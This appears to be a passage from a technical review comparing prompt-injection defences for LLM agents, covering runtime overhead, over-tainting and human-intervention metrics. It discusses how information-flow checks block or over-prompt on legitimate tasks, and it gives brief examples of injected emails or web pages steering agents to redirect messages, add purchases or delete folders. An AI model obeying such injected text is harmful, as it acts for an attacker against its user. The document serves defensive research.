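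Total tokens per task avoid the second problem but still disagree. Adding input and output gives a ratio of 3.8 for GPT-4o in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' data, and 4.0 for Llama and 11.7 for Gemini in He and colleagues'. The introduction to *AttriGuard* gives CaMeL a token ratio of about five, which matches neither of the paper's own two models. All the models in the table are old by now, and a newer one might write a working program on the first attempt more often, which would save CaMeL some retries.

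Hosted models also add noise. He et al. noticed that results varied between runs even with fixed settings, and they believe the main reason is that providers send requests to different versions or machines. They repeated their main experiments five times for AttriGuard and the undefended agent, but the CaMeL timings may not have been repeated as often.

The choice of tasks may matter more than the choice of model. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model must write the whole program before it sees the screen, so it has to prepare for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. The average plan had the following size:

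| | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls in the plan | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Conditional branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a computer-use plan is fallback steps that don't run on a given attempt, but the planning model still has to write them while the user waits. An overhead ratio measured on AgentDojo's short office tasks is therefore a poor predictor of CaMeL's overhead on a desktop.

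Sequeira and colleagues' task set also differs because it adds AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks to AgentDojo. CaMeL completed none of the added tasks, which Sequeira and colleagues explain by saying that the planner can't turn them into a complete plan. If it gives up early, the failures would lower CaMeL's average time, which could be one reason its 26.60 s is the shortest in the table.

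### Benign and attacked runs

An attack changes both the numerator and the denominator of the overhead ratio. An undefended agent that obeys an injection carries out the attacker's task as well as the user's, which raises C₀ and makes the defence's overhead look smaller. He et al. use this to explain why AttriGuard barely increased token use on Gemini. They had expected its reruns to double the token count, but the undefended agent was already using extra tokens on the injected tasks.

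An attack can also increase the defence's work, which raises C₁. Bhagwatkar and colleagues timed their defences on the full AgentDojo benchmark with and without attacks, and the ratio rose in some cases and fell in others. Their second filter, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary private data from tool calls.

| Defence and model | Ratio, benign runs | Ratio, attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizer, GPT-4o | 2.5 | 2.2 |
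| Sanitizer, GPT-4o | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Sanitizer, Qwen3-32B | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The Sanitizer's reported 2.5-fold speed-up over CaMeL comes from attacked runs, in which CaMeL took 8,417 s in total and the Sanitizer took 3,348 s. On benign runs, CaMeL took 839 s and the Sanitizer took 700 s, so the Sanitizer was only 1.2 times as fast.

These data also allow a rough estimate of the missing CaMeL baseline. On benign runs, the Sanitizer took 3.3 times as long as no defence on the full benchmark, and CaMeL took 1.2 times as long as the Sanitizer on banking and Slack. Multiplying these gives CaMeL an overhead ratio of about 4. The same calculation gives about 9 for attacked runs. Neither estimate is precise, because the calculation assumes that the Sanitizer slows banking and Slack tasks about as much as the others, and because the group's mean times don't match its totals divided by the number of tasks.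 Still, the benign estimate is far below the 12.95 that Li and colleagues found and the 14.4 calculated from He and colleagues' timings.

Attacked runs also change the mix of tasks, because AgentDojo pairs each user task in its banking workplace with more injection tasks than each one in Slack. Banking accounts for 16 of the 37 benign tasks in the two workplaces (43%), but 144 of the 249 attacked pairs (58%). A defence's average overhead could therefore differ between the two settings even if its overhead on each user task were the same with or without an attack.

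Two papers don't state whether they measured benign or attacked runs. AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so Li and colleagues' 200 runs must include attacked runs unless they repeated tasks. Wen and colleagues' undefended total of 0.82 million tokens would average about 8,500 per run over 97 benign runs, which is plausible, but only 1,300 over the 629 attacked pairs, which seems too low for an agent that has to read tool descriptions and results.

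Benign runs are the right choice for estimating the everyday burden on users, because most runs of a deployed agent contain no attack. Attacked runs are useful for estimating how much an attacker can increase the defence's running time and monetary cost.

### Who did the measuring

All five groups in the comparison table were promoting their own defences, and each found that its defence had lower overhead than CaMeL. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some groups reported results unfavourable to their own systems. ToolFence was slightly slower than PromptArmor, a simple filter, and AgentSys used more tokens than both Progent and another defence, DRIFT.

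The more likely problem is unequal effort. Researchers know how to configure their own system and have a reason to remove its unnecessary calls, but they usually run a rival's code unchanged. Li and colleagues kept the other defences' original settings where they could, and used the same model for CaMeL's planner and its quarantined model so that CaMeL wouldn't benefit from a stronger one. Using the same model for both also prevented CaMeL from using a small, fast model for simple extraction, which is one of the easier ways to reduce its overhead.

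Foerster and colleagues are the exception, since they built on CaMeL instead of competing with it. Their work isn't independent either, because two of them, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote CaMeL. A comparison by a group with no defence of its own would be more useful than another ratio from a competitor.

### Cost per completed task

The overhead ratio treats a failed attempt as if it were worth as much as a successful one. To correct this, divide the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of tasks completed. If s₀ is the share of tasks that the undefended agent completes and s₁ is the share completed with the check, the ratio of costs per completed task is

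Q = R × (s₀ / s₁).

Suppose an undefended agent spends 10 s on each of 100 tasks and completes 80, which takes 1,000 s in total, or 12.5 s per completed task. With a check, the agent spends 20 s on each task and completes only 60, which takes 2,000 s in total, or 33.3 s per completed task. The overhead ratio is 2 per attempt but 2.7 per completed task.

Wen and colleagues report enough data to apply this to real systems. The table below combines their token totals with the completion rates they measured without attacks, assuming the totals also come from runs without attacks.

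| Defence | Tokens relative to no defence | Tasks completed | Tokens per completed task, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63.5% | 1.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.9 | 58.5% | 3.1 |
| Progent | 3.2 | 63.4% | 3.2 |
| AgentSys | 4.0 | 64.4% | 3.9 |
| CaMeL | 7.4 | 30.0% | 15.7 |

CaMeL's overhead relative to no defence more than doubles when it is measured per completed task, because CaMeL completes fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The change is small for the other defences.

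Measuring overhead per completed task instead of per attempt can change which of two designs looks faster. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on Agent Security Bench with and without the reviewer that grants missing permissions. Removing the reviewer cut the time per attempt from 1.8 to 1.5 times that of the undefended agent, but it also lowered the completion rate under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. The undefended agent completed 40.1%. With the reviewer, ToolFence therefore took 1.63 times as long per completed task as the undefended agent, and without the reviewer it took 1.68 times as long.

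Overhead per completed task is valid only if the running times and completion rates come from the same runs. In He and colleagues' attacked runs on Gemini, CaMeL completed 42% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 33%, because the attack derailed it. The ratio of CaMeL's running time to the undefended agent's therefore falls from 14.4 per attempt to 11.4 per completed task. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 38% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 58%. Combining these completion rates with the times from the attacked runs would wrongly give a ratio of 21.8.

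Foerster and colleagues report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system needs five attempts to reach a given completion rate, its overhead should include all five, plus the work of recognising the successful one.

Cost per completed task doesn't predict how long a user would have to keep retrying, because many failures are permanent. CaMeL completed none of the additional AgentDyn tasks in Sequeira and colleagues' test, so its cost per completed task there is infinite, and running it again would probably not help. The completion rate therefore has to appear next to the cost.

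### A procedure for measuring overhead

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It needs no special equipment, only a log of every model call and tool call.

1. **Fix the set-up.** Record the exact version of each model, the policies, the retry limit and the time limit. State whether any stored permissions or other saved work are available at the start, and measure a new installation separately if they are.
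2. **Run benign tasks in pairs.** Run each task with and without the check, using the same agent, model and starting data. Alternate the two versions so that a slow hour at the provider affects both, and repeat each pair several times. Choose tasks that resemble the intended use, including some long ones.
3. **Count every call.** Include quarantined models, reviewers, filters, policy writing, rewritten programs and tool descriptions. Record input and output tokens separately for each model, and use the provider's bill to check the total.
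4. **Keep the failures.** A run that crashes, gives up or reaches the time limit stays in the data with the time and tokens it used. Record whether each run completed the user's task.
5. **Take out the human wait.** Pause the clock when a permission prompt appears and restart it when the answer arrives. Report the number of prompts and the waiting time separately. If no people take part, let a script approve the acceptable actions. Skipping them instead, as Zhong and colleagues did in the RTBAS timings, changes what the agent does next.
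6. **Report more than one ratio.** Give the median and 95th percentile of the time with and without the check, and of the difference within each pair. For money and tokens, give the totals and their ratio. Add the completion rates and the cost per completed task.
7. **Test attacks separately.** Give each user task the same weight as in the benign runs, even if it has more injections than the others, and publish the results in their own table.

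AgentDojo alone is too small for a reliable 95th percentile, because only about five of its 97 tasks lie beyond it. Repeating the same tasks reduces noise from the model and provider but doesn't show how the check behaves on other tasks. An uncertainty range should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, with all their repeats, instead of treating each run as independent.

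## Over-tainting: false alarms and lost tasks

Over-tainting means marking data or an action as untrusted or secret even though no risky input affected it. It is a major reason agents with information-flow checks complete fewer tasks or interrupt their users so often.

In the Project X example, the assistant has read three emails, one of them from an attacker, so its context is now untrusted. Suppose the user then asks it, in the same session, to book the small meeting room for Friday at ten. The room and time come from the user, and the attacker's email plays no part in the booking. But the check gives the call the label of the whole context, so the call fails the trusted-action policy. The call would fail even if the outside email had been a harmless newsletter, and every later consequential call in the session would fail too.

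The untrusted label is only partly correct for the summary for the manager. It is correct for the text, which derives from untrusted emails. But the user decided to send the summary and supplied the manager's address, so the label is wrong for both the decision and the address.

### How labels build up

Computer scientists call this build-up label creep. *APPA* (2026) proposes a way for agents to recover from it and proves that a run's label can only tighten, until no further reading changes it.

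Suppose a single agent's task takes n tool calls, and one of them, at a random position, brings in untrusted data. That call and all later ones carry the untrusted label, so on average (n + 1)/(2n) of the calls are tainted, or slightly more than half. If four of 20 calls bring in untrusted data, the first comes at position 4.2 on average, and an average of 84% of the calls are tainted.

Dividing the work among several agents limits the spread, because an agent that hasn't received the sensitive data keeps its old label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using randomly generated tasks and no language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, this share was about 5 percentage points higher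 when all messages went through a central coordinator than when the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly. Adding agents lowered the share, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but no layout eliminated the problem. The simulation counts a tainted call as lost utility even if a policy would allow it, so it measures how labels spread rather than how many tasks fail.

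Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint, their after-the-fact auditor, with a baseline modelled on FIDES that treated any path from an outside source to a risky tool as evidence of influence. In half of their benchmark's 400 scenarios, the outside data does not affect the risky tool call. The baseline wrongly flagged 106 of these 200 scenarios, while NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 16. The baseline also missed 92 of the 200 scenarios in which the data did affect the call.

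These numbers don't measure how often the real FIDES over-taints. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which suggests a problem with the set-up. The path rule also leaves out FIDES's ability to keep untrusted text away from the planner.

### Labels for a context, a region or an argument

Finer labels reduce over-tainting, but someone has to supply the extra detail. The table compares three levels of labelling on the room booking and the Project X summary.

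| What carries its own label | Room booking | Summary for the manager | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole context | Fails | Fails | None |
| Each region of the context | Passes if only the user's request influenced it | Passes if the attacker's email did not influence it, since the manager may read the other two | Working out which regions influenced the call |
| Each argument of the call | Passes if the room and time come from the user | Passes if the address comes from the user and the policy allows an untrusted body | Classifying every argument and tracing its source |

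Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue for labelling each argument of a tool call separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. With a single label for the whole call, a policy can't treat the two differently. If it accepts the label, an attacker can redirect the email, and if it rejects the label, the agent can't do the task.

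PACT assigns each tool argument one of six roles, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum trust level for each role. It made no errors on small test suites when the researchers supplied the true source of every value. In practice, software has to infer both the roles and the sources. On 20 real tools, it assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly. When the software is unsure, PACT uses the more restrictive label, which brings back some of the over-tainting.

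PACT also loses some protection. Suppose an email tells the agent to delete a folder that the user mentioned earlier. The folder's name comes from the user, so the argument passes the check, even though the attacker caused the deletion. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. To stop them, the system must also label the decision to make the call, which brings back the problem of a tainted context unless the system hides the email from the planner, as FIDES does.

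Classifying arguments takes considerable work. Santos-Grueiro wrote policies for 24 types of action, which required classifying 149 fields and writing 141 tests. An audit found 18 problems in the initial policies, including approvals that the agent could take from ordinary text. The finished policies caused no false blocks in 100 prepared workflows, but these tested only whether permitted values got through, not whether a live agent could finish the task. In a separate test of live coding agents, 231 of 400 runs completed their task safely. In 61 of the failures, the agent proposed a well-formed action that the system did not authorise. The results don't show how many of these refusals were mistakes.

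The other option is to estimate which inputs influenced a call, as RTBAS does. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, while missing a real influence in 3.9% of runs. Removing more labels would require accepting more misses, and a missed influence can let an attack through.

### Asking or blocking

When over-tainting makes a check fail, the user gets a false alarm if the agent asks for approval, and the task may fail if the agent blocks the action.

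Zhong and colleagues measured how task completion depends on the user's answers to approval requests. They wrote 37 test cases in which an agent handles private data while shopping, making payments or booking flights. One baseline, which asked for approval before every tool call, completed none of the tasks if the user refused every request and 91% if the user approved them all. With RTBAS, an agent whose user refused every request still completed 40% of the tasks using the model judge and 43% using the attention screener, because those tasks needed no approval. The researchers attribute one lost task to over-tainting, which occurred when a flight search picked up the label of the user's booking history.

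A completion rate means little for a system that asks the user, unless the researchers also state how the simulated user answers. Switching the same check from blocking to asking can turn a poor completion rate into a good one, but it can also increase the number of false prompts from none to many.

### Lost tasks in the FIDES experiments

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, a system that blocks actions, so over-tainting appears in their results as lost tasks. They ran FIDES and a basic agent that reads all text directly on AgentDojo without attacks. Each rate in the table is an average of five runs. The last column is calculated from the other four, with every task weighted equally.

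| Model | Agent | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 52% |
| o1 | Basic | Off | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 81% |
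| o1 | Basic | On | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 45% |
| o1 | FIDES | Off | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 78% |
| o1 | FIDES | On | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 62% |

With GPT-4o, turning on the policy checks halved the basic agent's completion rate, a loss of about 40 of the 97 tasks. The travel tasks were an exception because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

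At least half of the 40 lost tasks could have been planned from the user's request alone. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that only 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, meaning that outside text has to steer the agent. Even if the checks stopped all 20, they must also have stopped about 20 others. The basic agent lost those because it had read untrusted text before it acted.

FIDES recovered some of these tasks, but its completion rate fell because hiding text confused the planner and the policy checks then blocked some of the remaining calls. With GPT-4o, hiding text lowered the completion rate by 21 percentage points, and the checks lowered it by another 9. With o1, the drops were 3 and 16 points. A better model can learn to handle hidden text, but the checks block forbidden calls whichever model is used. With newer models, the loss from hiding text may have shrunk further,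 while the losses from the policies probably persist.

The planner can also taint its own context needlessly. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched the list of channels even though the user had already named the ones it needed. The list was untrusted, so reading it caused later calls to fail.

Fan and colleagues more recently ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models. With the three strongest, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. They attribute PACT's remaining errors mainly to wrong roles and sources. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES, because the models and labels differ, but they show that labelling individual arguments has not removed the problem in practice.

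The losses can be much smaller when a tainted context triggers closer inspection instead of a block. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a privacy defence that works this way. Once the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares its outgoing messages with those records and blocks any message that reveals something from them. On harmless requests that needed no sensitive information, the agent completed 72.4% of tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. The comparison doesn't show the loss relative to an undefended agent. FlowSeal leaves prompt injection to other defences. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of a fixed rule, because the inspecting model can make mistakes.

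### False alarms in the RTBAS privacy test

Zhong and colleagues also counted unnecessary prompts across their 37 cases. They report false-positive rates of 8.1% for the model judge, 16.2% for the attention screener and 29.7% for the baseline that always asks.

The paper swaps its written definitions of false positives and false negatives, defining a false positive as a failure to detect a leak of private data. But the always-ask baseline can't miss a leak, and its false-negative rate is zero. Its 29.7% false-positive rate must therefore measure unnecessary prompts, which is how the discussion of the results uses the figure.

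The percentages are also out of all 37 cases (3, 6 and 11 of them), whereas a false-positive rate normally covers only the cases in which an alarm would be wrong. The fourth method hides all private data and never prompts the user, so the 19 cases it missed are all those that required a prompt. That leaves 18 in which an alarm would be wrong.

| Method | Cases with an unnecessary prompt | Share of all 37 cases | Share of the 18 cases needing no prompt | Needed prompts missed, out of 19 |
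|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 3 | 8.1% | 17% | 4 |
| Attention screener | 6 | 16.2% | 33% | 4 |
| Always ask | 11 | 29.7% | 61% | 0 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0% | 0% | 19 |

False-positive rates calculated the usual way are thus about twice the published ones. The published figures would also change with a different mix of test cases, even if the methods behaved the same.

The judge raised false alarms in three cases and the attention screener in six. Even if the screener's six include all three of the judge's, a difference at least this one-sided would arise by chance a quarter of the time. The evidence that the judge raises fewer false alarms than the always-ask baseline is stronger, because they differ by eight cases. If the baseline's false alarms include all of the judge's, the corresponding probability is below 1%.

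The test also defines an unnecessary prompt narrowly. If a user asks the agent to book a flight and the agent must send the airline a credit card number, a prompt counts as correct because private data leaves the system, even though most users would approve it. If any prompt for an acceptable action counted as a false alarm, many of the 19 "needed" prompts would be false alarms too.

### Why most prompts can be needless at a low error rate

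When dangerous calls are rare, even a low false-alarm rate makes most prompts needless. Suppose one tool call in 200 is dangerous, and the check catches every dangerous call but also flags 8% of the harmless ones. In 200 calls, the user would see one justified prompt and about 16 needless ones (0.08 × 199), so about 94% of the prompts would be needless.

In general, if a share p of calls is dangerous, the check catches a share d of those, and it flags a share f of the harmless calls, then

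needless share of prompts = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

The 8% in this example is an assumed rate per harmless call. The judge's published 8.1% is similar, but it is a share of all test cases, and one case can contain several calls. Among cases that needed no prompt, the judge's rate was 17%. At that rate per harmless call, 34 of every 35 prompts would be needless. Even at 8%, the user would see about 160 needless prompts for each justified one if only one call in 2,000 were dangerous. At the original rate of one dangerous call in 200, half the prompts would be justified if the check flagged only about 0.5% of harmless calls.

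False alarms also cluster, which an average doesn't show. Once a context is tainted, it stays tainted, so a user might work all morning without a prompt, open one outside email, and then get a prompt for every consequential action until the session ends.

### When the user asks the agent to obey outside text

Some researchers argue that part of this burden is justified. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The web page determines what the agent buys, so an attacker could add something expensive to the list. The untrusted label on the purchase is therefore correct, and the agent should ask the user first. They consider many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks inherently unsafe for the same reason. Costa and colleagues likewise say that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were intended,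 because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

The completion rates support this for FIDES. In banking, nine of the 16 tasks (56.25%) are not data-dependent, and FIDES with o1 completed 56.2%. In Slack, 12 of 21 tasks (57.1%) are not data-dependent, and FIDES completed 54.3%. FIDES may not have completed exactly these tasks, since some planners succeeded by guessing. But the totals suggest that most of the remaining losses in these two workplaces come from tasks in which outside text has to guide the agent, and more precise tracking would not recover those tasks.

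With GPT-4o, the basic agent lost about 15 of the 21 Slack tasks when the checks were on. Only nine Slack tasks are data-dependent, so at least six of the lost tasks were not, and those could have gone ahead under a more precise check.

Researchers also disagree about which tasks are inherently unsafe. Zhong and colleagues object to posting a summary of an untrusted web page in a Slack channel, because the summary could carry an injection to other readers and their agents. Costa and colleagues treat sending a summary as safe if the user chose the recipient and the planner never read the source. They differ on whether the check should protect only the agent's own actions or also the people and agents who receive its messages. Researchers should classify the tasks before running the test, because if they wait until they see which tasks failed, they can dismiss almost any lost task as unsafe.

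A correct label also doesn't guarantee that a prompt will help. The user can easily notice a gift card among the baking ingredients, but a changed account number on a bill is much harder to spot, and a prompt that only shows the number gives the user little basis for refusing.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation. A coding agent that installs a package may take several commands from the package's instructions, and prompting the user for each one would quickly become tiresome, even if every label were correct. Endorsement reduces the repetition by letting the user approve the instructions once instead of approving each command taken from them.

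## Counting human interventions: HITL load and TCR@k

Prompts to the user and lost tasks have to be counted together, because a check can reduce one by increasing the other. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft proposed two measures that combine them. HITL load is the total number of human interventions an agent needs across the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks it completes with at most k interventions each.

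### The two formulas

Suppose a test has n tasks, t₁ to tₙ, and the agent attempts each of them once. Its attempt at task tᵢ produces a trace τᵢ, which is the sequence of tool calls it made. ⟦tᵢ⟧ is the set of all traces that complete the task, so τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧ means that the agent succeeded. Finally, v(τᵢ) is the number of calls in the trace that fail the policy check, which is how often the agent has to ask the user. Then

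HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over every i for which τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧

TCR@k = (1/n) · |{i : τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧ and v(τᵢ) ≤ k}|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of tasks in this set". TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without any help. TCR@∞ puts no limit on interventions, so it equals the ordinary completion rate. A request for endorsement also counts as one intervention.

The table below applies both measures to four invented tasks. The first agent asks before every consequential call. The second asks only when a call fails an information-flow check. The third works like the second, but the user can also endorse an email. The top four rows give the number of interventions.

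| | Always ask | Check | Check with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say when Friday's first meeting starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book a room for Friday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out three requests in a supplier's email | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pay a bill described in a file (all three agents fail) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **HITL load** | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **TCR@0** | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| **TCR@1** | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| **TCR@3** | 75% | 75% | 75% |

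The always-ask agent has a load of 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, because the five prompts in the failed task don't count. With the check, the room booking needs no prompt, since the context is still trusted when the agent makes the call. The supplier's email taints the context, so its three requests need three approvals unless the user endorses the email.

The load can also be calculated from the TCR@k values. A completed task that needed three interventions is missing from TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2, so adding up the gaps counts every intervention once:

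HITL load = n · Σ (TCR@∞ − TCR@k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For the always-ask agent this gives 4 × (50% + 25% + 25%) = 4. Under this formula, the load is zero whenever TCR@0 equals TCR@∞, however low both are. An agent that completes half its tasks unaided and fails the rest therefore has a load of zero, although Kolluri and colleagues describe a load of zero and a TCR@0 of 100% as equivalent.

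### Comparing with an agent that always asks

Kolluri and colleagues designed the measures to support an argument about how to judge these checks:

1. Agents in real use already ask a person before consequential actions, to guard against attacks and the model's own mistakes.
2. An information-flow check identifies calls that comply with the security policy. Asking about those calls adds no security.
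3. An agent that asks only about the remaining calls is therefore as secure as one that always asks, and it interrupts the user less.
4. The fair comparison is therefore with an agent that always asks, and not with an undefended agent that never does.

Earlier papers blocked every call that failed the check and reported the completion rate, which is TCR@0. They compared this with the completion rate of an undefended agent, which runs every call as if a user had approved it, or TCR@∞. This comparison was easy to make because AgentDojo has no simulated user to answer approval prompts. It is also a reasonable way to measure how much the check reduces task completion for someone who would otherwise let the agent run freely. But it gives the undefended agent unlimited approvals and the defended agent none.

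Counting interventions has a large effect on the results. With OpenAI's o4-mini, FIDES completed 53.2% of AgentDojo tasks without intervention, compared with 32.8% for the agent without a check. With unlimited approvals, FIDES completed 75.7% and the agent without a check completed 70.1%. Comparing FIDES without intervention to the other agent with unlimited approvals makes FIDES appear 17 percentage points worse.

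The first premise is broadly true. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found approval prompts in 15 production systems, and Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI all ask about individual commands by default. However, Claude Code has an "always allow" option, and Copilot CLI lets users grant permission for a whole session. Users who choose these options see fewer prompts than under the always-ask baseline, so a check would spare them fewer prompts than the comparison suggests.

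A more recent test includes both baselines. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow checks to an agent's shell, the tool through which it runs text commands on a computer. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will do, so Flowsh monitors which files and servers the command reads as it runs. It holds back changes to files until they pass the check or the user approves them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they are sent.

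The Flowsh evaluation ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge-work tasks, such as managing email and sorting software issues, and on the 89 tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Each task ran three times in each of two settings. In one, an ideal approver allowed every call except those an attacker had influenced. In the other, no approver was available, so Flowsh blocked any call it could not clear.

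| Setting | Agent | Knowledge tasks completed | Prompts per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Prompts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With approver | Always ask | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| With approver | Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| No approver | Undefended | 94.1% | 0 | 77.9% | 0 |
| No approver | Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

Flowsh scores 35 points lower than the undefended agent on the knowledge tasks and 16 points lower on Terminal-Bench, but it blocked all 40 simulated attacks on the knowledge tasks, while all 51 attacks on the undefended agent succeeded. Compared with the always-ask agent, Flowsh produces 82% fewer prompts on the knowledge tasks and 96% fewer on Terminal-Bench, but scores 8 and 10 points lower, respectively. Some of that loss is unrelated to labels. In 21 Terminal-Bench runs, the agent failed because it needed a background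 process, such as a server, and Flowsh ends all processes when a command finishes.

The right baseline depends on what the user would do without the check. The top two rows apply to someone who now approves every command, and the bottom two apply to someone who runs the agent unattended.

### How Prudentia lowers the count

The planner in FIDES has no information about which policies apply to its tools until a call fails, and by then it may already have tainted its context. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to take the policies into account when planning. They changed only the planner's instructions and tools, not the enforcement code, so a bad plan can cause extra prompts but can't get a forbidden call past the check.

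Prudentia's planner reads the policy in each tool's description and tracks the label of its own context. Before it opens a variable containing untrusted text, it must call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text, and list the consequential calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then make those calls first, while the context is still trusted, or query the quarantined model instead of opening the variable.

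If the agent does need the text, it can ask the user to endorse the variable's contents before opening it, which relabels them as trusted and leaves the context clean. Or it can open the variable without asking and have the user approve each later call that requires a trusted context.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless email that is labelled untrusted and contains a ten-item to-do list. Each item requires one consequential call. The user must approve all ten calls if the agent opens the email without endorsement, but if the user endorses the email, the agent can complete the list after that single intervention.

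In general, if c such calls follow, endorsement requires one intervention and the alternative requires c. Prudentia therefore instructs the planner to request endorsement only if it expects more than one such call. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent only had to display this information, so it opened the calendar entries and the email without endorsement and finished with no interventions, whereas requesting endorsement would have added one.

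The planner has to estimate c before reading the text. If it plans for one item and finds ten, the context is already tainted and the user faces ten prompts.

Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for private data. In principle, a user could mark such data as public and let the agent send it anywhere. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether sharing is acceptable depends on the situation, and approving each call accounts for that better than a blanket release.

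### Results by model

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo without attacks, five times each. They used no human participants, but let every call go ahead and counted those that would have needed approval. The agent with the basic check reads all text directly, so it makes the same calls and completes the same tasks as the always-ask agent. The two differ only in how many calls need approval.

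| Model | Measure | Always ask | Basic check | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HITL load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| | TCR@0 | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| | TCR@∞ | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
| o3-mini | HITL load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| | TCR@0 | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| | TCR@∞ | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| o4-mini | HITL load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
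| | TCR@0 | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| | TCR@∞ | 70.1% | 70.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | HITL load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| | TCR@0 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| | TCR@∞ | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

The basic check reduced the load with every model without reducing the number of completed tasks. The reduction varies more across models than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that existing checks cut interventions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, but that range is for o3-mini. With o4-mini the factors are 1.4 for the basic check and 1.3 for FIDES, and with GPT-5 both are about 1.3.

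FIDES, which hides untrusted text, needed far fewer interventions than the basic check with o3-mini, but slightly more with o4-mini and GPT-5. It also completed more tasks with these two models, which can increase the number of interventions. TCR@0 doesn't have this problem, and by that measure FIDES beat the basic check with all four models.

Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With o4-mini, its load was roughly half of FIDES's, and it completed almost as many tasks. With o3-mini, the difference in load was within the variation between runs, but Prudentia's unaided completion rate was 9 points higher. The load fell most with GPT-5, from 41.3 to 7.3. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both load and TCR@0. GPT-4o is the only non-reasoning model of the four, and it may not have followed Prudentia's long instructions reliably. All four models are old, and the pattern suggests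 that current models would do at least as well as GPT-5.

The reduction in prompts requires more model turns. With o4-mini, Prudentia averaged 9.2 turns per AgentDojo task and FIDES averaged 5.5, with every task weighted equally. Over 97 tasks, that is about 355 extra turns to avoid 17.6 interventions, or 20 turns for each one. At 2 s per turn, avoiding one prompt would add 40 s to the agent's run time. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 1.9 to 2.5 times as much as FIDES, depending on the workplace. Kolluri and colleagues didn't try to reduce this overhead, but they suggest running the planning calls in parallel with other tools or training the instructions into the model.

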